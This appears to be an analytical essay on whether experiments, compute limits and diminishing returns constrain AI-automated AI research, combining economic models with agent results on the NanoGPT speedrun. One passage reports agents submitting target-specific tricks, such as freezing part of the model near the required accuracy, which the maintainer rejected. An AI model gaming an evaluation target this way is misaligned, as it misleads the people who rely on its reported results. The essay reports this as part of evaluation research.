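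Benjamin Jones also calculates what would happen if machines became infinitely productive, with *θ* = −1 and the same one-third share. Progress would be 2.25 times as fast if they did so in all the work that machines do now, and 1.44 times as fast if they did so in half of it. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of what people do, progress would be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90 percent, it would be 225 times as fast. By the same formula, it would be 900 times as fast at 95 percent.

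In this model, research cannot accelerate tenfold until AI takes over about half of people's research tasks, however well it does them. If AI took over 60 percent of the tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive to reach that acceleration, and at 80 percent, about 10 times. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He also warns that anyone who averages a model's test scores over many questions implicitly assumes *θ* = 1, and so overstates the value to research of strengths in some areas.

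In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones) and Tonetti apply a similar model to the whole economy and get much smaller numbers. They find that total output would rise by only 18 percent if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of the economy, and infinitely productive software would add about 2 percent to output, or less if tasks substitute for one another as poorly as Jones and Tonetti think.

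The results differ partly because Jones and Tonetti assume less substitution between tasks than Benjamin Jones does. The other reason is that their calculation doesn't move the people and equipment that did the automated third of the work to the remaining two-thirds. If they moved and were equally productive there, the remaining tasks would get 50 percent more resources, and the gain would be nearly 80 percent instead of 18 percent.

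The table compares the three models when AI does part of the work at no cost and without limit. The shares are based on what the work cost before AI took it over.

| Share of the work AI does | Jones and Tonetti, resources stay where they are | Amdahl's law | Benjamin Jones, money moves to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 60% | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 6.25 times |
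| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 400 times |

Going from 90 to 95 percent multiplies output by about 1.3 in the first model, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. The gain therefore depends a great deal on whether people and money can move to the remaining tasks.

Some historical evidence suggests that the range of automated tasks matters most. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in American businesses from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over new tasks. The estimate comes from a preliminary draft and relies on ChatGPT's research tool to determine when each task was automated, a method Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

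How quickly AI takes over new tasks is also one of the main disagreements about the future. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists expect much less growth than AI developers do largely because economists see weak links as a serious constraint. The blogger Bayesian Investor, replying to Charles Jones in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that Jones's fastest scenario has economic growth reaching only 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent by then. If that is right, weak links could limit growth a lot today but soon stop doing so.

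### Moving people to the work that remains

Researchers can weaken a bottleneck by moving from the tasks AI has automated to the ones it hasn't, so that more of the remaining work gets done. In *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, bottlenecks hold back growth for longer when people make this move slowly.

Suppose that 25 of a laboratory's 50 researchers write code, the other 25 design experiments and interpret the results, and every project needs equal amounts of both kinds of work. If AI takes over all the coding and nobody changes jobs, the same 25 people limit the number of projects, and output doesn't rise. If the programmers switch to designing experiments and interpreting results, output doubles if they are as good at it as their colleagues and rises by half if they are half as good. A laboratory's early gains from a new model may therefore be much smaller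 than its gains after a year of retraining and hiring.

Reorganising can also create new bottlenecks. Fletcher, in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, describes AI as moving bottlenecks as well as making research faster. If AI moves every idea on a researcher's list forward by one step, the researcher may end up with twenty half-finished projects that all need attention at once.

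### Can cheap labour replace scarce judgement?

A laboratory with cheap AI labour can also change how it uses its scarcest skill. Suppose a researcher spends three days choosing an idea and two days testing it, and 30 percent of the ideas work. The researcher then averages 0.06 successes a day. If AI takes over the testing, the researcher spends only three days on each idea and averages 0.1 successes a day. This is the increase of about 1.7 times that Amdahl's law predicts.

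But now that testing takes none of the researcher's time, spending three days on each choice no longer makes sense. If half a day's thought gives a success rate of 10 percent, the researcher has 0.2 successes a day, 3.3 times as many as at the start. Judgement is still scarce, but each success requires less of it. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this gain because it applies to a fixed way of working.

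The history of computing suggests that this kind of substitution has limits. Benjamin Jones notes that a computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a similar example and explains that people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. The comparison may be too pessimistic for AI, which, unlike earlier computers, can also suggest hypotheses.

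The two research projects with Claude Opus 4.8 support both views. When an automatic score showed which ideas were good, easy trial and error replaced judgement about which idea to try, but it did much less to replace judgement about what a result meant.

Ideas are also easier to test in some fields than in others. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that nearly every stage of software development happens on a computer, including testing, so AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times. A new drug or computer chip has to go through physical tests, which AI cannot repeat so easily. AI researchers also test their ideas on computers, but many of these tests require a lot of computing power. In the example of the researcher who chooses ideas faster, the number of tests rises tenfold, from one every five days to two a day, so the laboratory gets the full benefit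 only if it can afford the computing power to run them.

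## Does the need for experiments limit what better AI can add?

A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works usually has to train a model with it, because no theory reliably predicts how a change in training will affect what a model learns. Careful thought can rule out bad ideas and catch errors in the code, but several plausible ideas usually remain, and researchers have to test them to find out which work. If AI produces ideas and code ten times as fast while the laboratory keeps the same chips, many of the new ideas will have to wait to be tested.

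AI developers spend much more on experiments than on the final training of the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which about 10 percent went to final training runs. The share was about 12 percent at Z.ai and about 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest went to experiments, and some went to producing synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

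Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives newer totals for computing power but doesn't separate experiments from final training. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and development and half to serve customers. Research had a larger share in 2024, but OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled during 2025, so the amount used for research probably at least doubled.

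Laboratories now use these chips to run AI agents as well as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the number of chips is fixed, a laboratory has to give up experiments to run more copies of a model, but not to switch to a better model that needs the same computing power.

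### Substitutes and complements

How much a better model adds depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which combines two inputs into one output. The elasticity, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use *σ* percent more of it per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above one and complements when it is below one, in which case a shortage of either limits output.

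In symbols,

research effort = [*γK*^ρ + (1 − *γ*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

*K* is experimental compute, *γ* is its weight, and *L* is the labour of people and AI. The exponent *ρ* plays the same role as *θ* in Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

Suppose experimental compute (*K*) and labour (*L*) both start at 1 and have equal weights, so research effort is also 1. Better AI then multiplies labour by ten while compute stays fixed. If *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1, and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.82. Adding more labour shrinks the second term towards zero, so research effort can never exceed 1/0.5, or 2. If *σ* is 2, *ρ* is 0.5, and research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.33, and can keep rising without limit as labour grows. The table adds two intermediate cases, and all the values are illustrative.

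| *σ* | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Ceiling | Gain from 1% more labour, after × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.09% |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 0.39% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | none | 0.76% |

At the starting point, 1 percent more labour adds 0.5 percent to research effort in every row. So *σ* hardly affects the value of the first small improvement in AI, but it strongly affects the value of one made after AI has multiplied labour many times.

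The effect of the first improvement depends on the weights instead. If a laboratory minimises its costs, each input's weight at the starting point equals its share of spending. In replies to critics, Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, which would give computing a weight of 59 percent. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give computing a weight of two-thirds. With that weight, 1 percent more labour adds only 0.33 percent to research output at first, and the ceiling at *σ* = 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.5.

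Even at *σ* = 1, where there is no ceiling, a weight of two-thirds means that multiplying labour by ten raises research effort to only 2.2 times its original level, instead of 3.2 times. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this weight cuts the return to automated research to a third of what it would be if computing power were no constraint. All their estimates then fall below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more outside inputs.

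### What four laboratories chose to buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that people did all the research labour and that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for its research. Under these assumptions, they could infer *σ* from how the mix changed as relative prices changed.

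Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Whitfill and Wu estimate *σ* at 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of computing power leads a company to use about six times as much of it per employee. Labour and computing power therefore look like good substitutes, so better AI could greatly speed up research on the same chips.

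But larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. This version gives a *σ* of −0.10. In theory *σ* can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of large experiments rises too.

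The same history can support both results. Suppose, for example, that a company's wages stay the same, the price of computing falls to a quarter, and its research computing per employee rises 30-fold. The company now spends 7.5 times as much on computing per employee despite the lower price, which suggests that computing has been replacing labour. Now suppose that its largest training run also uses 30 times as much computing as before. A full-size experiment then costs 7.5 times as much, yet the company runs just as many of them per employee. It has not replaced these more expensive experiments with labour, which suggests that labour could not replace them.

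We can't tell from the data which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year, a ratio based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs that year. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates if it were the same every year, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. The estimate based on large experiments is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio means that the number of such experiments never changes.

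The result for raw computing power is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of one. With equal weights, a *σ* of 0.89 would still allow research effort to rise about 300-fold before it reached the ceiling, so the difference from one would hardly matter. Whitfill later agreed with a critic that the analysis had left out better algorithms, which also make experiments cheaper. Including them would lower the estimate of 2.58 but leave the one based on large experiments unchanged.

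Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They say the data are poor and it is unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow. The answer determines which of the two estimates to believe.

### Getting more from each experiment

Some sceptics use an estimate from other industries because there is no good one for AI research. A *σ* of 0.7, which one study found for American manufacturing, would limit any speed-up to about fivefold with equal weights. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), argues that such figures are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. AI researchers also have options that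 a washing-machine factory lacks, such as testing an idea on a much smaller scale.

Davidson thinks *σ* most likely lies between 0.83 and 1 in AI research. He concludes that scarce computing power would do little to slow the early stages of an acceleration. That is true for a tenfold increase in labour, which raises research effort 2.8 times if *σ* is 0.83 and 3.2 times if it is 1. But a thousandfold increase raises research effort 10 times in the first case and 32 times in the second, so the value of *σ* within his range matters earlier than he suggests.

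Better researchers can save computing power by choosing experiments more carefully. If better judgement raises the share of experiments that lead to an improvement from one in ten to one in five, the same chips produce twice as many improvements. A system that finds more bugs before a run starts has a similar effect, because a run with a bug uses as much computing power as any other.

Researchers can also stop bad experiments early. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, each test takes ten days on one machine, and ten of the ideas work. The tests take 1,000 machine-days. If an AI system detects and stops the 90 failures after two days, the total falls to 280 machine-days, so the laboratory can test about 3.6 times as many ideas in the same machine time. However early the system detects failures, the ten successful tests still take 100 machine-days, which limits the gain to tenfold. The gain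 shrinks if the system also stops some runs that start slowly but would have succeeded.

Using smaller models may save the most compute. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*, which is mainly about safety research, describes the trade-off. Suppose an experiment requires running a large model a million times, and the AI researcher that sets it up needs only a thousand runs of the same model. Greenblatt suggests it would be worth using ten times as much AI labour to find an equally useful experiment on a model that takes a hundredth as much compute to run. The total compute would fall from 1,001,000 runs to the equivalent of 20,000, so the same chips could support 50 times as many experiments. Greenblatt expects small experiments to be somewhat less useful than large ones. But in this example, even an experiment with a tenth of the value would be worth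 running, as long as many small experiments together can reveal what a large one would.

Small experiments have already answered some questions about large models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to shift towards work that needs few large experiments, such as improving prompts and the software around a finished model. More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that quality.

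The last argument fails if experiments must grow with the largest models. Companies have mostly used more efficient algorithms to train better models, which may need larger tests. Davidson replies that the world can now run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. Yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. One reader of his post objected that each company may still have run as many of its own experiments as before. A company that once spent $1 million on training a model and now spends $100 million can still spend half of that on 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size. If so, the record doesn't show whether companies could have kept improving their algorithms without those experiments.

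Another reader imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but whose staff think a tenth as fast and are, at best, only as good as OpenAI's median employee. The reader expected it to progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If better labour matters that much below the present level, it would be a strange coincidence if it stopped mattering just above it. Davidson considered this probably the strongest argument against a strict need for large experiments. A defender of the strict view could answer that the slow company would have idle chips, whereas researchers at real companies keep asking for more. Those requests show that computing power is scarce, but researchers would make them even if better labour could partly replace it.

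### Improvements that work only at large scale

Small experiments are a poor guide if the best improvements work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence of this from a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. It looks at how fast better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If both rates lasted five years, the total improvement would be almost 100-fold at the leading scale and about 8-fold at small scale.

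A laboratory that tested such an algorithm only on small models would underestimate it and might discard it. Even if AI researchers found it by reasoning alone, the laboratory would get the full benefit only in a large training run. Better AI would then need more computing power both to discover improvements and to use them.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second need with an extreme case, in which

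capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power for training. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling only *A* leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. Doubling only *T* raises capability to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400.

The difference between large and small scale may come from companies' incentives rather than being inherent. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had much more reason to look for algorithms that suit large models than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of chips might instead look for and find ways to make better use of small training runs. A long period of fast progress in algorithms without growth in computing power would be good evidence for this, but there has been no such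 period in the recent history of AI.

### Work that has to happen in order

More chips don't let researchers run experiments in parallel when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in a row, each lasting a week, and researchers take another week to interpret each result and prepare the next test. The project takes 40 weeks. If AI cuts each week of thinking to minutes, the project still takes about 20 weeks because, as in Amdahl's law, the step that wasn't sped up limits the total. More researchers or chips can then shorten it further only if they make the individual experiments faster.

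Standard models of research leave out this delay. Ho and Whitfill point out that in the model most economists use, enough researchers could make any amount of progress almost at once. They describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra research effort can achieve. A sudden increase in AI labour then speeds up progress only to a certain point. As the software improves, the limit rises and more of the extra labour becomes useful, so progress can still accelerate, but the acceleration takes longer to build up. Ho and Whitfill add that the parameters of Trammell's model are harder to estimate than those of the standard model.

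Training a new model is one of the longest waits in AI research. Epoch AI finds that the training time of developers' leading language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. So after an AI system designs a better successor, months may pass before the successor can help with research.

Developers choose this duration to some extent. In Forethought's example, a developer whose training becomes 30 times as efficient could make its next run a third as long and its next model ten times as large, measured in compute. If progress became very fast, developers would have more reason to keep runs short, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. So far, they have let training runs get longer.

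### Experiments in the physical world

In laboratory and field sciences, a better algorithm doesn't make the experiment itself faster. Cells still take hours to divide, and a plant breeder who gets one harvest a year needs ten years for ten rounds of selection.

Moderna finished designing its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later. Most of that time went to testing it in people and preparing to produce it. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days, less than 1 percent of the total. Governments saved far more time by paying for production before the trials had finished.

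Better AI can still raise output in these fields by making better use of each experiment. If 10 percent of the drugs that enter clinical trials work and AI raises this to 11 percent, the same number of trials produces 10 percent more useful drugs, even though no trial becomes shorter. A breeder who can predict from a plant's genes how it will grow might also skip some rounds of planting, although the predictions would have to rely on data from earlier harvests.

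AI research has an advantage here because better software makes AI experiments cheaper. But as in medicine, a small, fast test may not predict the result of a full one. A training method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, just as a drug that works in a dish of cells can fail in patients.

### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill propose to settle the dispute by experimenting on the research process. Laboratories could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well, a shortage of computing power would limit progress less than the sceptics believe. Laboratories could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in progressively larger ones. Other experiments would vary algorithms and training data separately, because better data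 may have contributed more to past progress than better algorithms.

Such experiments would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which computing prices, wages and the size of models all changed together. But finding out whether an algorithm works at the scale of the leading models would still require a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

A year later, in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomised trial of labour and computing budgets among the data they wanted, and noted its cost. METR's attempts to speed up the training of a language model don't provide this data, because they count the cost of AI agents and the cost of experiments as a single budget. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making a trial cheaper by using AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still for laboratories to ask research managers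 how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The managers' answers would have to be more precise than most managers could manage. With equal weights, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.33 if *σ* is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1, and by 1.46 if it is 2. With ten times the labour, the multiples are 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3, which differ enough for a trial to detect. Few laboratories could hire ten times as many people for a trial, but a laboratory could run ten times as many AI agents, provided that the agents don't take computing power from the experiments.

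## Do better systems soon run out of easy improvements?

Researchers usually make the easiest improvements to a piece of software first, so the remaining ones are harder. A better AI system may add little if earlier systems have already found most of the improvements it can find, but it may add a great deal if it can make progress where they stalled.

Economists saw research getting harder long before AI did any of it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that across various industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while progress per unit of effort fell sharply. For example, keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s. They conclude that steady percentage growth continues only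 because research effort keeps increasing.

### How quickly software research gets harder

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to software:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^a × *A*^(−b).

*A* is the efficiency of the software, *I* is the research effort, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *a* sets how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and *b* sets how quickly improvements get harder as the software gets better. The ratio *a*/*b* measures the returns to research. If effort grows by 1 percent a year, efficiency eventually grows by *a*/*b* percent a year.

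Erdil and colleagues estimate a ratio of about 0.83 for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. *GATE* takes about 1.25 from the same work as a typical value for software. To keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate, a field must multiply its research effort by 2.3 each time efficiency doubles if the ratio is 0.83, and by 1.7 if it is 1.25. After ten doublings, it needs more than 4,000 times its original effort at a ratio of 0.83 and about 250 times at 1.25.

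Under this equation, a single improvement in AI speeds up progress only for a while. Suppose a better system permanently adds 10 percent to a field's research effort, which is otherwise growing steadily. Progress speeds up at first, but the field reaches the harder improvements sooner, and growth returns to its old rate. If the ratio is 0.83, the software ends up about 8 percent more efficient than it would have been without the better system, and if the ratio is 1.25, about 13 percent. In AI research, better software also adds to research effort, so a ratio above one could lead to self-sustaining acceleration.

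The estimates are shaky. The intervals for other kinds of software are wide, and it is often unclear whose effort to count. The number of people working on the best chess engines starts low and grows fast, while the number working on any game-playing program grows more slowly. If efficiency grows by 40 percent a year, for example, the ratio is 0.8 if effort grows by 50 percent a year and 2 if it grows by 20 percent. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

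### Low and high apples

The equation describes the state of a technology with one number, its efficiency, so it doesn't distinguish between easy and hard improvements made so far. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that this distinction matters when AI agents do research on their own. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. A person and a robot may each pick four apples but leave the tree in very different states, because the robot takes only low ones.

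In their model, the share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

*λ* × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−r_H x_H).

The agent's reach, *λ*, is the share of all improvements it can find. Spending on people is *x*_H and spending on the agent is *x*_A, while *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which each unit of that spending yields improvements. The first term covers the improvements within the agent's reach, which both people and the agent search for, while only people search for the rest.

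Suppose a laboratory spends nothing on people, its agent has a reach of 0.6 and a search rate of 5, and each run has a budget of ln(6)/5, or about 0.36 units. One run finds five-sixths of the improvements within reach, which leaves 0.6/6 + 0.4, or 50 percent, of all improvements unfound. A better agent, with a reach of 0.7, would leave 0.7/6 + 0.3, or 41.7 percent.

Doubling the old agent's budget has the same effect, since 0.6/36 + 0.4 is also 41.7 percent. But however much the laboratory spends, at least 40 percent of the improvements will remain with the old agent, compared with 30 percent with the new one.

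The table shows what the next run finds, as a share of all the improvements that existed at the start.

| Earlier runs by the old agent | Next run by the old agent | Next run by the new agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 58.3% | 1.17 |
| One | 8.3% | 16.7% | 2 |
| Two | 1.4% | 9.7% | 7 |
| Three | 0.2% | 8.6% | 37 |

Where no agent has searched before, the new agent finds 17 percent more improvements than the old one, which matches the percentage increase in reach. After two runs of the old agent, the new agent finds seven times as many as the old one would on another run. But the difference between them is 8.3 percent of the original total in every row. The ratio rises only because the old agent is running out of improvements it can find. So if a new model is reported to find seven times as many improvements as its predecessor, the ratio may depend more on how thoroughly the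 predecessor had searched than on how much better the new model is.

The new agent soon runs out of easy improvements too. If it does the third run and then a fourth, the fourth finds only 1.6 percent. If an even better agent arrives after every run, with reach rising from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the last three runs find 16.7, 11.1 and 10.2 percent. The amount found per run approaches the 10 percent that each new agent brings within reach. So agents make steady progress only if their ability keeps rising, whereas in most models of automated research a better AI speeds up progress even if it never improves again.

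Faster search has no such effect. An agent that searched 17 percent faster for the same money, but still had a reach of 0.6, would find only about 5 percent more than the old agent in every row of the table, because it would be looking for the same improvements.

### When to go back to people

People search more slowly than agents in this model but can find everything, so each unit of spending on them finds the same percentage of what remains. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that a laboratory should spend on agents first and then on people. If people have a search rate of 1, the laboratory should switch to people after one run of the old agent. At that point, a little more spending on either would find the same amount, and after that the agent's returns fall faster. With the better agent, the laboratory should spend about 25 percent more on the agent before it switches.

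The example also assumes that improvements are spread evenly across levels of difficulty. If only 2 percent of them, instead of 10 percent, were within the new agent's reach but beyond the old one's, the new agent would find 2.2 times as much as the old one after two runs. If 20 percent were, it would find 13 times as much. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents will find relatively few improvements in pretraining, because it takes so long to learn whether a change works at scale. They expect more from prompts and the software around a model, where changes are easier to test.

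These guesses are hard to check in advance. The model defines an easy improvement as one the agent can find, so nobody knows how many improvements have become easy until somebody tries a new agent. The model explains why progress stalls and then jumps, but it doesn't predict the size of the next jump.

### What agents find in well-optimised software

Some evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Each contestant builds on the previous record. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. METR (2026) describes the contest as a small-scale version of pretraining with an unusually good public history. AI agents are credited in four of the recent records.

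Cunningham and Shetty describe the agents' contributions as shallow. One replaced slow loops with a faster library and saved about 1.2 percent of the time. Another combined two operations to avoid storing intermediate results and saved about 0.9 percent. By contrast, a human contributor invented Muon, a new method for updating a model during training, which saved 21 percent. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models.

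This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Muon came in October 2024, when the record was still above 30 minutes. No contribution since January 2025 has saved more than 8 percent, and six typical human contributions that METR later examined saved 1.6 percent on average. By that standard, the agents' improvements were slightly small but not unusual. Muon's wider use is a better reason to call it a deeper improvement than the size of its speedup.

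Agents have found similar improvements elsewhere. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on his own code for training a small model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together reduced training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that an agent in early 2026 could add between a week's and a month's worth of professional work to well-optimised software. They stress that running the agent twice does not double that amount.

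### What a 1 percent improvement costs

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to try out its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The measure suits agents whose progress is fast at first and then levels off. In the apple-picking example, with a human search rate of 1, the old agent's horizon is 0.9 units of spending and the new agent's is 1.2. After one run of the old agent, its horizon falls to zero, while the new agent's would still be 0.44.

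METR first had to estimate how much human labor improvements take. Two leading contestants said that six of their records, which together saved 9.8 percent of the training time, had taken about 142 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussions. For the six records, Claude's estimates came to 37 percent below the contestants' total, so METR scaled up all of Claude's estimates. The result was about 16 hours for each 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

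METR then gave six AI models the record from March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 graphics processors. Training times vary from run to run, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again. The other four models made real improvements, with horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, improvements that would have taken a person two to three working days.

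These results fit the pattern in the table of apple-picking runs. Opus 4.8 scores less than 8 points above GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about half a year of progress at the recent rate. On code that people had optimised for two years, GPT-5 found no improvement, while Opus 4.8 found a 1.5 percent improvement. The ratio between their results is therefore infinite, though the absolute difference is small.

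The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected tricks that depended on the exact target, such as freezing part of the model once it had almost reached the required accuracy. The agents spent much of their effort on small adjustments to settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them combinations of a few settings. But after studying its own logs, it also rewrote the code that loads the training data, and the maintainer liked this change best.

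The size of the horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are 2.5 times as productive as METR assumes, Opus 4.8's horizon falls by 96 percent, and GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead. The true cost of human work is probably higher than METR's figure, which leaves out both the time contestants spent discussing ideas and the earlier research that inspired some of them. Including these costs would make the agents look better.

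The agents also used resources wastefully. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, because METR gave the agents constant access to the processors. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. METR thinks a better set-up would reduce the agents' costs without changing the horizon or the largest improvement much. This is plausible for an agent that has stopped making progress, but the newer models' results were still rising slowly after several thousand dollars of spending.

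The agents started from the March record, which already included improvements by other agents, so there was less left to find. METR first tried starting from a much older record, but the models remembered some of the later records, and Opus 4.7 openly applied them. Developers may also have trained their models on the contest, which could make an agent look better or worse than it would on a new problem. The study measures only agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much they could help the contestants.

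Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI, ran agents on another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time and restricts what contestants may change. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990, but the two models together used about 14,000 hours of processor time.

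A later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, includes 18 models. After 24 hours, Claude Fable 5 needed 3,010 steps and Opus 4.8 needed 3,180. Prime Intellect's percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290, so Fable 5 had saved about two and a half times as many steps as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, while Opus 4.8 reached 3,018 after three. Some of this difference may come from the longer run, and newer models may have seen earlier records during training.

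### Sixty-eight open problems

In some mathematics tests, an improvement of a few percent doesn't count. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave AI models 68 unsolved conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the ones he judged most interesting and difficult from 652 open problems. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time.

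GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra scores 166 on the general capabilities index, compared with 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gain in measured ability was small.

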